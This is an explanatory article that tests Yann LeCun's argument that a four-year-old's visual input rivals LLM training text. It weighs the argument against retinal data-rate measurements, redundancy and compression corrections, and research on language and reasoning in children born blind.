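# LeCun's Comparison of a Four-Year-Old's Visual Data with LLM Training Text, and the Replies from Redundancy and Blind Children

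## The argument and its arithmetic

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest AI language models take in as text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. He has made the comparison in lectures and interviews since at least January 2024, usually as a short calculation on one slide. Critics reply that visual input is highly repetitive, so its bytes should count for less, and that children blind from birth learn to talk and reason without it.

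LeCun is a professor at New York University and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). After twelve years as Meta's chief AI scientist, he left to found AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to language models with a reported $1 billion from investors (The Next Web, *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, July 2026). He therefore has a commercial stake in the conclusion.

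### Language models and world models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of writing. LeCun describes the procedure in a March 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. The network uses only the preceding text to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, it draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and predicts again. A text-only model has learned from writing alone, without images, sound or action.

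This kind of training needs no human labels, because the text itself contains the right answer. LeCun calls it self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting hidden or future parts of the data from the parts it is given. He had tried the same approach on video for at least ten years before it succeeded with text. He tells Manyika he had hoped that a system that could predict what happens next in a video would learn how the world works, for instance that it has three dimensions and that objects move independently. Video proved much harder than text. Because a vocabulary is finite, a network can score every entry in it, but no one knows how to assign useful probabilities to every possible next frame. LeCun's current design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), avoids the problem by predicting an abstract summary of the missing input and ignoring details such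 as the texture of a carpet.

LeCun wants to build AI systems that have a world model. Given an estimate of the state of the world at time *t* and an action the system might take, a world model predicts the state at time *t* + 1. It only needs to represent enough to choose between actions. A system with a world model can test a plan internally before acting on it. Brown University (2026) reports his view that building such systems will require images, video, audio and other noisy data that LLM developers tend to ignore.

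### The premises

LeCun usually gives the argument in a few sentences and leaves some steps unstated. A fuller version has four premises, in which "raw bytes" means the size of a signal as a nerve carries it or a disk stores it, before any compression.

1. By the age of four, a child has received at least as many raw bytes through the eyes as the largest LLM receives as training text.
2. Raw bytes are a fair measure of how much a learner can find out about the world from each source.
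3. People get most of their knowledge, including the world model that human-level intelligence depends on, from observing the world and acting in it, and much less from language.
4. Text holds too little information for a system to build such a world model by predicting words, and the supply of unused text is too small to make up the difference.

Conclusion: training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

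The sum on the slide is relevant only to premise 1. LeCun states premise 3 in the Lex Fridman interview, where he moves straight from the byte counts to the claim that most of our knowledge comes through "observation and interaction with the real world, not through language". Asked in the same interview whether a system could build a world model by predicting words, he says "most probably no", because language has such low bandwidth. The part of premise 4 about supply comes from a written version of the argument, in which LeCun calls text "too low bandwidth and too scarce a modality" for learning how the world works. Le (2025) copies this version into his notes in *Model Distillation*.

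Premise 2 is often left unstated, but without it a large number of bytes would prove nothing about learning. The 2025 forum post *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI*, though written by someone who disagrees with him, also presents the argument as resting on data volume: text carries less raw data than other formats, so human-level AI needs training on sensory input. The objection from redundancy challenges premise 2, and the objection from blind children challenges premise 3.

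### Two versions of the sum

LeCun presented the first version at the University of Washington on 24 January 2024, in the slides of LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*. The text side has two factors:

10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes per token = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

For the child, he starts from 16,000 waking hours in the first four years, which comes to about eleven hours a day. He then takes 2 million optic-nerve fibres, a million from each eye, and has each carry 10 bytes per second:

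16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

LeCun rounds this to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ and writes that the child has seen "50 times more data than an LLM". On 28 March he showed the same calculation at Harvard, in a second deck also titled *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), and added that a child overtakes the LLM within 300 hours. That follows from his figures. Two million fibres at 10 bytes per second carry 20 megabytes per second, and at that rate 2 × 10¹³ bytes arrive in a million seconds, or 278 hours, which a baby would reach in less than a month.

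The text figure of 10¹³ (ten trillion) tokens was high for its time. Elsewhere in both decks, LeCun puts a typical LLM's training data at 1 to 2 trillion tokens. He meant the larger figure to represent roughly all the public text on the internet.

LeCun had changed three of the inputs by 10 September 2025, when he spoke at a New York University seminar. The slides are in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025).

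| | January and March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of training text | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 3.0 × 10¹³ |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Text in total | 2.0 × 10¹³ bytes | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
| Waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic-nerve fibres, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Vision in total | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes |
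| Vision divided by text | about 55 | about 1.2 |

LeCun's revised figures reduced the child's lead by a factor of 45. He cut the data rate per fibre tenfold, which accounts for most of the reduction. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from the text, which he revised to three times as many tokens, each one and a half times as large. Changing only the text would have lowered the ratio to about 13, while changing only the fibre rate would have lowered it to just under 6.

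He gives no reason on the slides for either change. The rise from two bytes to three may be bookkeeping, since two bytes can label at most 65,536 different tokens and a larger vocabulary needs a third. The rise in tokens is more awkward for premise 4. Ten trillion tokens was supposed to be about all the public text there was, and eighteen months later he was counting thirty trillion. (There is also a slip in the new slide. LeCun writes that a person would need 450,000 years to read the text at 12 hours a day and 250 words a minute. At that pace 2 × 10¹³ words take about 300,000 years, and 450,000 fits the 8 hours a day he assumed in 2024. The byte counts do not depend on it.)

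The claim on the slide weakened accordingly, from "50 times more data" to "more data". On the 2025 figures, a child needs about 12,500 waking hours to match the LLM, a little over three years instead of a few weeks. The margin is thin enough that small changes in the assumptions reverse it. At four bytes per token, the text comes to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which puts the LLM ahead. At three bytes per token, the text matches the child's visual data at about 38 trillion tokens. Cutting the visual bytes by about a fifth is now enough to put the text ahead, while the first version could have withstood a fiftyfold cut.

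LeCun's conclusion stayed the same through these revisions. In the 2024 slides he wrote that LLMs "can not approach human-level intelligence". In 2025 he called for training world models from sensory inputs in the heading above the revised sum, and that December, on The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), he said the plan to reach superintelligence by scaling up LLMs is "just never going to work". Since the conclusion survived a 45-fold change in the argument's main number, it probably never depended on the size of that number. If so, it depends mostly on premises 3 and 4, and the sum serves mainly to correct the intuition that an LLM has seen vastly more than any person could.

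### What an optic-nerve fibre carries

The fibre rate made the most difference between the two versions, and it is the input that physiologists have measured. The standard source is *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006), which reports recordings from ganglion cells in guinea pig retinas. The long fibres of these cells make up the optic nerve. Some recordings used an array of electrodes to pick up many cells at once, and others used a single electrode on a single cell.

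Koch and colleagues projected short films onto the retina. The films imitated what an eye sees in ordinary life: jumps of gaze, the flow of a scene past a moving animal, moving objects, and the small jitter of an eye that is holding still. Each film ran for 20 to 27 seconds, and they played it 60 to 100 times to separate signal from noise. A cell that produces many different patterns of spikes during a film can convey a lot of information. But if its pattern at a given moment also varies from one showing to the next, that variation is noise, because the picture is the same each time. Subtracting the noise from the total variation gives the cell's information rate, which averaged between 6 and 13 bits per second, depending on the type of cell.

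They estimated the whole nerve's rate by multiplying each cell type's rate by its estimated number of cells and adding the results. The guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 fibres. About 6,000 belong to brisk-transient cells, the fastest-firing type, which send 13 bits per second each, or 78,000 together. They estimated the numbers of the other identified types from how far each cell's branches spread and how much neighbouring cells overlap. They assigned the remaining 30% of fibres 9 bits per second each, the average for cells they had recorded but could not classify. The total for the nerve was about 875,000 bits per second.

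Dividing by the number of fibres gives 8.75 bits, or 1.1 bytes, per second per fibre. This supports LeCun's 2025 rate of 1 byte per second and is about a ninth of the 10 bytes he used in 2024. Earlier guinea pig recordings, in *Efficiency of information transmission by retinal ganglion cells*, gave higher rates of 21 bits (2.6 bytes) per second for brisk cells and 13 bits (1.6 bytes) for sluggish ones, but these are still far below 10 bytes.

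The older rate looks too high even as a theoretical maximum. Koch and colleagues also calculated each cell's coding capacity, the most it could convey at its average firing rate if its spikes were free of noise and independent of one another:

*C* = −[*R*Δ*t* log₂(*R*Δ*t*) + (1 − *R*Δ*t*) log₂(1 − *R*Δ*t*)] / Δ*t*

*R* is the number of spikes per second and Δ*t* is the width of the time slots, here 5 milliseconds. The cells' capacities ranged from about 20 to about 40 bits per second, and the cells used less than a third of their capacity. By the formula, a fibre would have to average about 16 perfectly reliable spikes per second to carry ten bytes (80 bits) per second, and the brisk-transient cells averaged 8.

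The step from guinea pigs to people is the weakest part of the estimate. Koch and colleagues did not record from human cells. They scaled up their guinea pig results because a human retina has about a million ganglion cells, ten times as many as a guinea pig's. This gives 8.75 million bits per second for one eye, roughly the speed of an Ethernet connection. Two eyes together would carry about 2.2 megabytes per second, against the 20 megabytes that LeCun quoted to Fridman. A 2024 forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, had already pointed out the tenfold gap, after checking his figure against an answer on a question-and-answer site. If human fibres carry as much as guinea pig fibres do, the child's total is 1.26 × 10¹⁴ bytes, 1.4 times the text in the 2025 version.

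Two features of the measurement complicate that ratio. First, Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, which they acknowledged is not quite true. Neighbouring cells respond to overlapping parts of the scene and partly repeat each other, so the nerve carries less information than the sum of its cells' signals. Second, the rate of 1.1 bytes per second is what remains after removing noise and some of the predictable patterning within each cell's signal, whereas three bytes per token is raw storage size, so the 2025 calculation favours the text.

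The amount of data a child has seen also depends on where it is measured. LeCun's choice of the optic nerve is reasonable, because everything the brain receives from the eyes has to pass through it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the human sensory systems gather at least a gigabit per second, while the information throughput of human behaviour is about 10 bits per second. Over 16,000 hours, the first rate gives at least 7.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes and the second gives about 72 megabytes. Neither total is a competing estimate of what LeCun was counting, because each measures a different quantity.

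LeCun has kept to the lower figures in 2026. In *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in his company, he told Gamble that each fibre carries about one byte per second and that the total is around 10¹⁴ bytes, the same order of magnitude as the text used to train a modern LLM. The Next Web reports that at the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, he again said the child's data and the internet's text were about equal in amount. By the best available measurement, this is right to within the uncertainty of the inputs, so premise 1 holds as a claim of rough equality. In the Gamble interview, LeCun drew his usual conclusion from the comparison: "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text."

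## Correcting the count for redundancy

Even if a child's eyes and an LLM's training text supply about the same number of bytes, a byte from one may carry less information than a byte from the other. A signal is redundant to the extent that parts of it can be predicted from the rest. Most of what an eye sends is very similar to what it sent a moment before, so critics say that raw bytes exaggerate how much a child takes in. They dispute premise 2, that raw bytes fairly measure what a learner can find out.

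### Compressing one side only

Lex Fridman raised the objection with LeCun on his podcast in March 2024. He suggested that language is "already very compressed" and holds more information for its size than visual data does. The AI researcher François Chollet said that "the actual information input of the visual system is under 1MB/s." LeCun was then using a figure of 20 megabytes per second.

The forum post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* originally cited Chollet's figure against LeCun, and also included a guess that the real information content of the child's 10¹⁵ bytes was orders of magnitude lower. A commenter replied that LeCun had compared uncompressed vision with uncompressed text, whereas Chollet had compressed only the vision. Text presumably compresses too, so LeCun's comparison misleads only if one compresses much more than the other, which the commenter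 noted neither man had addressed. The author agreed and removed the reference to Chollet.

Fridman's version also includes the idea that a few words can stand for a great deal of knowledge. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, give the example of the word "car", which takes up a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand. They describe a word as an index into a codebook that speaker and listener share. The word works because the listener already knows what cars are like, and most of the content is in the listener's head. This kind of compression depends on the reader, so no calculation about bytes can correct for it, though statistical redundancy is easier to handle.

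### The corrected ratio

A compression factor is the raw size of some data divided by its size after a compressor has removed the predictable content. Correcting both sides gives:

corrected ratio = (visual bytes / text bytes) × (text compression factor / visual compression factor)

By LeCun's 2025 figures, the child's lead disappears if vision is about 1.2 times as compressible as text. By his 2024 figures, vision would have to be about 55 times as compressible.

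The text factor is fairly easy to estimate because an LLM can serve as a compressor. The better it predicts the next token, the fewer bits are needed to record the actual one. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that Pythia-160M, a small open model, reaches a perplexity of about 50 on text it was not trained on. On average, this is equivalent to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens, which takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits per token to record. LeCun's 2025 calculation allows three bytes, or 24 bits, per token, so the factor is 24 / 5.6 ≈ 4.3.

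An older method gives a similar answer. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the information in English by having people guess a text letter by letter. Zheng and Meister use the usual round figure from this work, about one bit per character. LeCun counts three-quarters of a word per token, or about 4.5 characters including spaces, so a token holds about 4.5 bits and the text factor is 5.3. Both estimates of the factor are probably a little low, since larger models predict text better than Pythia-160M does, and a higher factor would favor the child in the comparison.

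Vision is harder to correct for. LeCun counts bytes in the optic nerve, after the retina has already compressed the data heavily. Video codecs commonly shrink raw pixels a hundredfold or more, but dividing the child's 10¹⁴ bytes by the same factor would be an easy mistake to make. Codecs exploit much of the same redundancy as the retina (neighbouring points look alike, and so do successive moments), so the division would remove that redundancy twice. The forum post *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on* counts 130 million photoreceptors, roughly the number in one eye, each sending ten bits per second, for a total of 162.5 megabytes per second. Scaling up from the guinea pig recordings of Koch and colleagues gives about 1.1 megabytes per second for one optic nerve. On these numbers, the retina reduces the data about 150-fold. One reply to the post also says that the vast majority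 of visual data never gets from the retina to the optic nerve.

The count for vision should be divided by how much further the optic nerve signal could be compressed. The two optic nerves together carry 2 megabytes per second at LeCun's 2025 rate, and Chollet's figure is less than 1, which suggests a factor of about 2. Chollet may have started from a different raw rate, since 1 megabyte per second is close to the estimate for a single eye. A factor of 2 is still believable, because the two eyes see mostly the same scene.

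In *Redundancy in the Population Code of the Retina*, Puchalla, Schneidman and colleagues (2005) reported evidence for a larger factor. They recorded from many ganglion cells at once in salamander retinas. Any two neighbouring cells shared only a moderate amount of information, but each cell had many neighbours, and the researchers estimated that the population represented the visual information about ten times over. The total from Koch and colleagues does not allow for this overlap.

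| Correction to the 2025 figures | Text factor | Visual factor | Vision divided by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Chollet's rate, text left alone | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Chollet's rate, text compressed too | 4.3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| Tenfold overlap between ganglion cells | 4.3 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Hundredfold video codec, wrongly applied | 4.3 | 100 | 0.05 |

If the text is compressed too, Chollet's figure supports LeCun's argument instead of weakening it. The figure would not have overturned the 2024 version of the comparison either. Going from 20 megabytes per second to 1 divides the visual data by 20, and compressing the text, counted at two bytes per token, divides it by about 2.9, so the child would still have had about 8 times as much data.

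If removing redundancy shrinks the text by a factor of 4.3, then on the 2025 figures the child's visual data would have to shrink by a factor of about 5 for the two to be equal. One estimate of the visual factor is higher than that and the other is lower. The higher one is based on salamanders and the lower one on a remark whose derivation is unclear, so neither deserves much weight. After the correction, there could plausibly be twice as much text as visual data, or somewhat more than twice as much visual data as text, but nothing here supports the claim that the child's visual data shrinks to a tiny fraction of the text.

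### Behaviour at ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister's contrast between a gigabit per second of sensory input and 10 bits per second of behaviour might seem to imply a far larger reduction. Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* describes this as a gap between an outer brain, which receives sensory signals, and an inner brain, which turns them into action, with rates that differ by a factor of 100 million. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that this factor is "the largest unexplained number in brain science".

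The factor of 100 million is not a compression factor for vision, though. Meister explains the lower rate as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. For example, a fast typist hits about ten keys a second, which at one bit per character is 10 bits per second. Small differences in how the fingers land do not count because they do not change the text. The method therefore measures how quickly people choose between actions. A baby watching a ball roll across the floor makes almost no such choices but may still be learning how balls roll.

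Meister suspects that the limit also applies to unconscious learning. He told Caltech Magazine that he would like to see proof that someone had learned something much faster than expected through unconscious processing, and that he knows of no such case. If he is right, a child keeps very little of what the eyes take in, and the raw total is almost useless as a measure of learning. But he is conjecturing about learning from measurements of performance, and even those measurements are disputed. Xie and Alanwar cite an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who argue that the limit applies to deliberate thought and that the unconscious control of movement carries far more information.

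### LeCun's defence of redundancy

In a post on X on 9 March 2024, which Xie and Alanwar cite, LeCun put the bandwidth of language at less than 12 bytes per second. (The reading speed on his slides, 250 words a minute, works out at about 11.) In the written version of the argument that Le copied into his notes, LeCun accepts that video is more redundant than text but considers this an advantage, because "redundancy is precisely what you need for Self-Supervised Learning to work well."

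His reasoning follows from how self-supervised learning works. A learner can predict the hidden part of the data only if it has something in common with the visible part. Television static has no redundancy, so no compressor can shrink it. By the previous calculation it is as rich as data can be, yet a system could watch it for ever and learn nothing. In a film of a falling cup, the early frames limit what the later ones can show, and a system that learns to use those limits has learned something about falling. Meta's *Self-supervised learning*, an explainer from LeCun's former employer, adds that a system can also learn from the agreement between different kinds of data, such as the sound and the picture in a video.

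The neuroscientist Horace Barlow eventually came to a similar view. In 1961 he proposed that the senses recode highly redundant input into statistically independent components. In a 2001 essay, *Redundancy Reduction Revisited*, he wrote that he had put too much emphasis on compression and economy but had been right that redundancy matters. An animal needs to know which things in the world tend to go together in order to decide what to do, and redundancy in its sensory input is the evidence for that.

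LeCun and his colleagues named a training method after Barlow. In *Barlow Twins*, they distort each image in two different ways and pass both versions through the same network, which turns each into a list of numbers. They then calculate a table of correlations, *C*, in which the entry *Cᵢⱼ* compares number *i* from the first version with number *j* from the second, across many images. Training reduces

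Σᵢ (1 − *Cᵢᵢ*)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *Cᵢⱼ*²

The first term is small when each number varies from image to image but is nearly the same for both versions of any one image. The network can achieve this only by picking up what the two versions have in common. The second term is small when different numbers do not repeat each other, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. So the method needs redundancy in its input to learn, and it produces an output with as little redundancy as possible. Chollet and LeCun are to some extent talking about different stages of this process.

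Experiments with young animals' and children's visual input give the defence some support. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) compares newborn chicks with image-processing networks of the same general design as LLMs, in matched visual environments. Two variants of the network, which relied on views close together in time usually showing the same thing, learned as the chicks did. An animal that walks around an object collects many slightly different images of it, which a compressor would treat as near-duplicates. The researchers regard these images as a natural form of data augmentation, the standard practice of training on altered copies of an image.

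Human data is scarcer. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) used recordings from cameras on young children's heads, equivalent to about one week of visual experience. Matching what a child of two and a half has seen would take about a hundred times more. The best networks also needed artificial changes to the images, such as distorted colours, so the redundancy in the recordings was not enough alone. A later study using similar recordings, *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), notes that children partly organise their own input by choosing where to look. A network trained on the recordings benefits from those choices without making any.

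Adults also organise what infants see. According to Indiana University's *The massive scale of daily-life input*, researchers collected 70 hours of head-camera video from ten infants, aged about three to 13 months, and ten of their caregivers. The infants' views contained more simple patterns and high-contrast edges than the adults'. The psychologist Linda Smith suggests that infants turn towards such things and that caregivers place infants where there are things they like to look at. If so, babies' visual input is unusually simple in the months when they have most to learn from it.

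### Repetition and learnable structure

LeCun's defence cannot mean that more redundancy is always better. A blank wall is about as redundant as a scene can be, but the commenter on *Data and "tokens" a 30 year old human "trains" on* notes that looking at a bedroom wall yet again has little or no effect on anyone's understanding of the world. A child sees a lot of walls, and LeCun counts every second spent looking at them at the full rate.

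William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby worked out a way to separate repetition from structure in *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning* (2001). They measure how much the past of a signal tells an observer about its future. Let *S*(*T*) be the entropy of a stretch of length *T*, which is the average number of bits needed to record it. The predictive information in a past of length *T* about a future of length *T′* is

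*I*(*T*, *T′*) = *S*(*T*) + *S*(*T′*) − *S*(*T* + *T′*)

If the two stretches have something in common, recording them together takes fewer bits than recording them separately, and the difference is the amount of information they share. Static scores zero because its past doesn't help predict its future. The blank wall also scores close to zero, because its future is so certain that there is almost nothing to learn about it.

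They let the future be infinitely long and asked how the predictive information grows with the length of the past, *T*. Entropy grows roughly in proportion to length, but the proportional part cancels out of the formula, so the predictive information always grows more slowly than the data. It can stop growing, as it does for a pattern that repeats exactly. If the signal comes from a process with a fixed number *K* of unknown quantities to learn, it grows as (*K*/2) log₂ *T*. If more data keeps revealing finer structure, it can grow as *T* raised to a power less than one.

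Because predictive information grows more slowly than the data, the differences between LeCun's versions of the calculation matter less than they appear to. In the logarithmic case, fifty times as much data from the same source adds (*K*/2) log₂ 50 bits, or about 2.8 bits for each unknown quantity, while 1.2 times as much data adds 0.13 bits for each. If predictive information grows as the square root of the data, fifty times as much data gives about seven times as much predictive information, and 1.2 times as much data gives about 1.1 times as much.

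It also means that a byte count cannot settle which of two different sources a learner could learn more from. That depends on how much structure each contains, and the source with fewer bytes may have more. LeCun may well be right that the physical world is the richer source, but he would have to show it by some means other than multiplying nerve fibres by seconds, because the same reasoning used to defend redundant bytes against the critics also undermines raw bytes as a measure.

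### The carpet problem

LeCun's own research gives another reason to doubt the raw total. Much visual detail, like the texture of a carpet, is impossible to predict. He told Fridman that if a camera pans around a room, a system might predict a wall and a light, but not what the painting on the wall looks like. He said his group's attempts to reconstruct missing parts of images and video in full were essentially "a complete failure". In RSIP Vision's *MICCAI 2023 Daily* (2023), he said that predicting everything in a video was useless, "probably impossible and even hurtful".

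JEPA is his way around this. During training, one encoder receives the complete input and another, usually identical, receives a version with parts missing or altered. Each encoder turns what it receives into a representation, a list of numbers that summarizes the input abstractly. A third network, the predictor, then tries to predict the complete input's representation from that of the damaged version. Because no part of the system has to reproduce the picture, the encoders can leave out the weave of the carpet, which would make the prediction worse, and keep the position of the table, which helps.

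Such a system can predict perfectly without learning anything if its encoders give the same summary for every input. Designers have to rule this out, and the first term in the *Barlow Twins* formula is one way to do it. That term is small only when each number's correlation across images is close to 1, which is impossible for a number that never changes from image to image.

The Decoder's *Well, it looks like Meta's Yann LeCun may have been right* reports on a study by LeCun's team in which a system trained this way learned basic intuitive physics from ordinary videos, with no physical rules built in. This is good evidence that highly redundant data can teach a system something about the world, though the system learned by discarding much of that data.

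The unpredictable detail is a problem for both the critics' correction and LeCun's total. A lossless compressor, which must restore the original exactly, removes what is predictable and keeps everything else, including the carpet. JEPA is designed to keep what is predictable and drop the rest. Xie and Alanwar collect figures that show how far apart the results can be. A language model trained mainly on text compresses patches of photographs losslessly to 43.4% of their original size, a factor of only 2.3. Another system stores a caption and a rough sketch of the image data at 0.003 bits per pixel, and generates a realistic picture from them. A colour pixel usually takes 24 bits, so that is a factor of 8,000. Most of the difference is detail that the second system invents, and LeCun's raw total counts the equivalent detail in a child's visual input in full.

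## Testing the argument on blind children

LeCun's third premise is that people get most of their knowledge from observing the world and acting in it. His calculation counts only visual data, which children blind from birth never receive. If the amount of visual data explained human intelligence, these children should fall far short of sighted children in language and reasoning. Critics say they don't, and conclude that the amount of visual data can't be the explanation.

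The objection comes up in forum debates about how much data people and LLMs learn from, where commenters have argued that any chart comparing the two should also show blind and deafblind people. Some commenters put vision at more than 99% of sensory data, while counts of nerve fibres suggest closer to 90%. By either estimate, a blind child misses most of the data a sighted child receives.

### Learning to talk

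About one child in 10,000 is born with a severe or profound visual impairment, so most studies of blind toddlers' language have had fewer than ten participants. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson (2024) studied 40 children, aged 7 to 57 months, in *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*. None could see more than faint light, and none had a diagnosed cognitive or developmental condition. Parents marked the words their child said on a standard checklist of up to 680 words. The researchers then used data from 6,574 sighted children to find the age at which the median sighted child says that many words. For example, a blind 30-month-old who says 300 words says as many as the median sighted 25-month-old, a delay of five months.

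The blind children's average delay was 7.2 months, which is substantial at an average age of 24 months. Individual children ranged from 11 months ahead to 44.5 months behind, and 19% were ahead of the sighted median. The delay also grew by about two weeks for each extra month of age, so the children's vocabularies were developing at roughly half the usual pace. Some of this growth may come from the method. A 12-month-old can't be 18 months behind, and the checklist, which was designed for children up to 30 months, doesn't count any other words a four-year-old knows. Even so, the blind toddlers showed no sign of catching up.

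The words themselves were much the same in blind and sighted children, mostly short, concrete nouns. But when Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025) matched each of 36 blind toddlers with two sighted children who had equally large vocabularies, they found that the blind toddlers said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see" (*Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*).

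*Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children* (Campbell, Righter and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that parents of blind children make up for the missing visual data by talking more or by describing what things look like. The study compared daylong recordings of 15 blind children aged 6 to 30 months with recordings of 15 sighted children of similar age and background. Both groups heard similar amounts of speech, with a similar range of vocabulary, and highly visual words made up about a tenth of what each group heard. The one reliable difference was that blind children heard somewhat more about past, future and hypothetical events (34% of verbs against 29%). With so few families, the study could rule out only large differences.

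### "Look" and "see"

The classic study of blind children's language is *Language and Experience* (1985), by the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman. They worked most closely with a blind girl they called Kelli, who took "look" to mean exploring with her hands when the word applied to her own actions. When they told her to look up, she kept her head still and raised her hands, while blindfolded sighted children tilted their faces towards the ceiling. When they told her to touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it, and when they said she could look, she felt it all over.

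She also knew that sighted people do something else. At four, she understood that colour belongs to physical objects and that only eyes can perceive it, according to *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025). Summarizing the same research, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) notes that young blind children also understand that a person can look without seeing.

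Kelli's case partly supports both sides. She learned a good deal about vision from conversation alone, which suggests that language carries more knowledge about the world than LeCun allows. But she gave "look" a meaning through touch, and a text-only model has no comparable sense.

### What blind adults know about appearance

The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University have tested how far this knowledge goes in adults who were born blind. Their participants judge verbs of seeing much as sighted people do. Both groups treat staring as intense and prolonged and peeking as brief, and distinguish a flash from a glow. *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind* found that blind people also did as well as sighted people on figurative expressions that describe understanding as seeing.

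Animals are a harder test because few people ever touch a whole elephant. Kim and colleagues gave 20 blind adults Braille cards naming animals and asked them to order the animals by size and height and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. On average, the blind group put the animals in nearly the same order as sighted people. Individual blind participants were less accurate, agreeing with a sighted reference group on 50% of the size ranking, compared with 81% for sighted participants. In the sorting tasks, the two groups' results correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants made a pile of white animals that included the polar bear, sheep and swan, while blind participants made no such piles.

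Sighted people describe colour more easily and consistently than any other feature. If blind people learned about appearance by memorizing descriptions, they should have done best on colour, but they did worst on it. The researchers concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, participants judged that bats have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds.

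Hauptman and colleagues found the same kind of inference with manufactured objects. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The blind participants gave a fairy-tale book more colours than an instruction manual, explaining that bright colours hold a child's attention. Their answers correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.59 on average, compared with 0.72 between sighted people. For a text-only version of GPT-4 from 2023, the correlation was 0.50. Colour has no equivalent in touch or sound, so both the blind participants and the model must have got this knowledge from language. But the blind participants could also reason from a lifetime of handling books and dealing with children.

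These studies only partly support the objection. Blind adults know a great deal about a world they have never seen, but their knowledge has gaps where vision would have helped. For example, *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reports that blind and sighted people agree that elephants are larger than bears, but only sighted people judge bears to be larger than cows. This pattern fits the view that vision supplies particular facts about appearance better than the view that it supplies general intelligence.

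### Number

Arithmetic tests reasoning more directly. Vision is the easiest way to tell how many things there are, and neural networks trained on pictures of groups of objects develop a sense of quantity without being programmed to. In *Précis of Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking*, Kanjlia (2020) tested whether people also need to see groups of objects to develop this sense, by comparing 24 adults blind from birth with 15 sighted adults of similar age and education. In one task they heard two sequences of tones and judged which had more, with measures to stop them from counting. The hardest pairs were as close as 16 tones against 15. The two groups were about equally precise. On a timed subtraction test, blind participants got 67% right and sighted participants 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

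In *Early visual deprivation does not prevent the emergence of basic numerical abilities* (2021), Crollen, Warusfel and colleagues found that blind children's number skills were similar to or better than those of sighted children. The blind children also did better on every test of verbal working memory, the ability to hold words or digits in mind for a short time.

This is strong evidence that numerical reasoning doesn't depend on vision, but weaker evidence about how much data it takes to learn. Kanjlia cites findings that babies can perceive small numbers within hours of birth, so evolution may provide some of the ability before a child learns from any data. An LLM doesn't inherit that ability. She also found that in blind people, parts of the brain that normally process vision respond to arithmetic, while neighbouring parts respond to sentences. A blind child therefore has less input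 than a sighted one, but more brain tissue available to process it.

### Where blind children fall behind

Besides vocabulary, blind children develop some other skills later than sighted children do. Sighted babies reach for objects they can see in the first months of life. Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson cite several studies in which blind babies began, at 8 to 12 months, to reach for objects they could hear. Sighted babies start reaching for sounds at about the same age, so blind babies learn this skill on time but lack the earlier, easier one of reaching for what they see. They also take longer to establish joint attention, in which a child and an adult knowingly attend to the same thing. In one study, five blind toddlers pointed less than sighted children and more often gestured towards nearby things with an open palm.

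Blind infants also tend to start searching for hidden objects later than sighted infants, and blind children tend to pass false-belief tests later than sighted children. In a typical test, the child has to predict that someone will look for a toy in its old place because that person doesn't know it has moved. Many versions require the child to work out what another person can see, so they are a poor measure of a blind child's general reasoning. A more serious problem is developmental setback, in which some children with profound visual impairment stop gaining language and social skills, or lose ones they had, usually in their second or third year.

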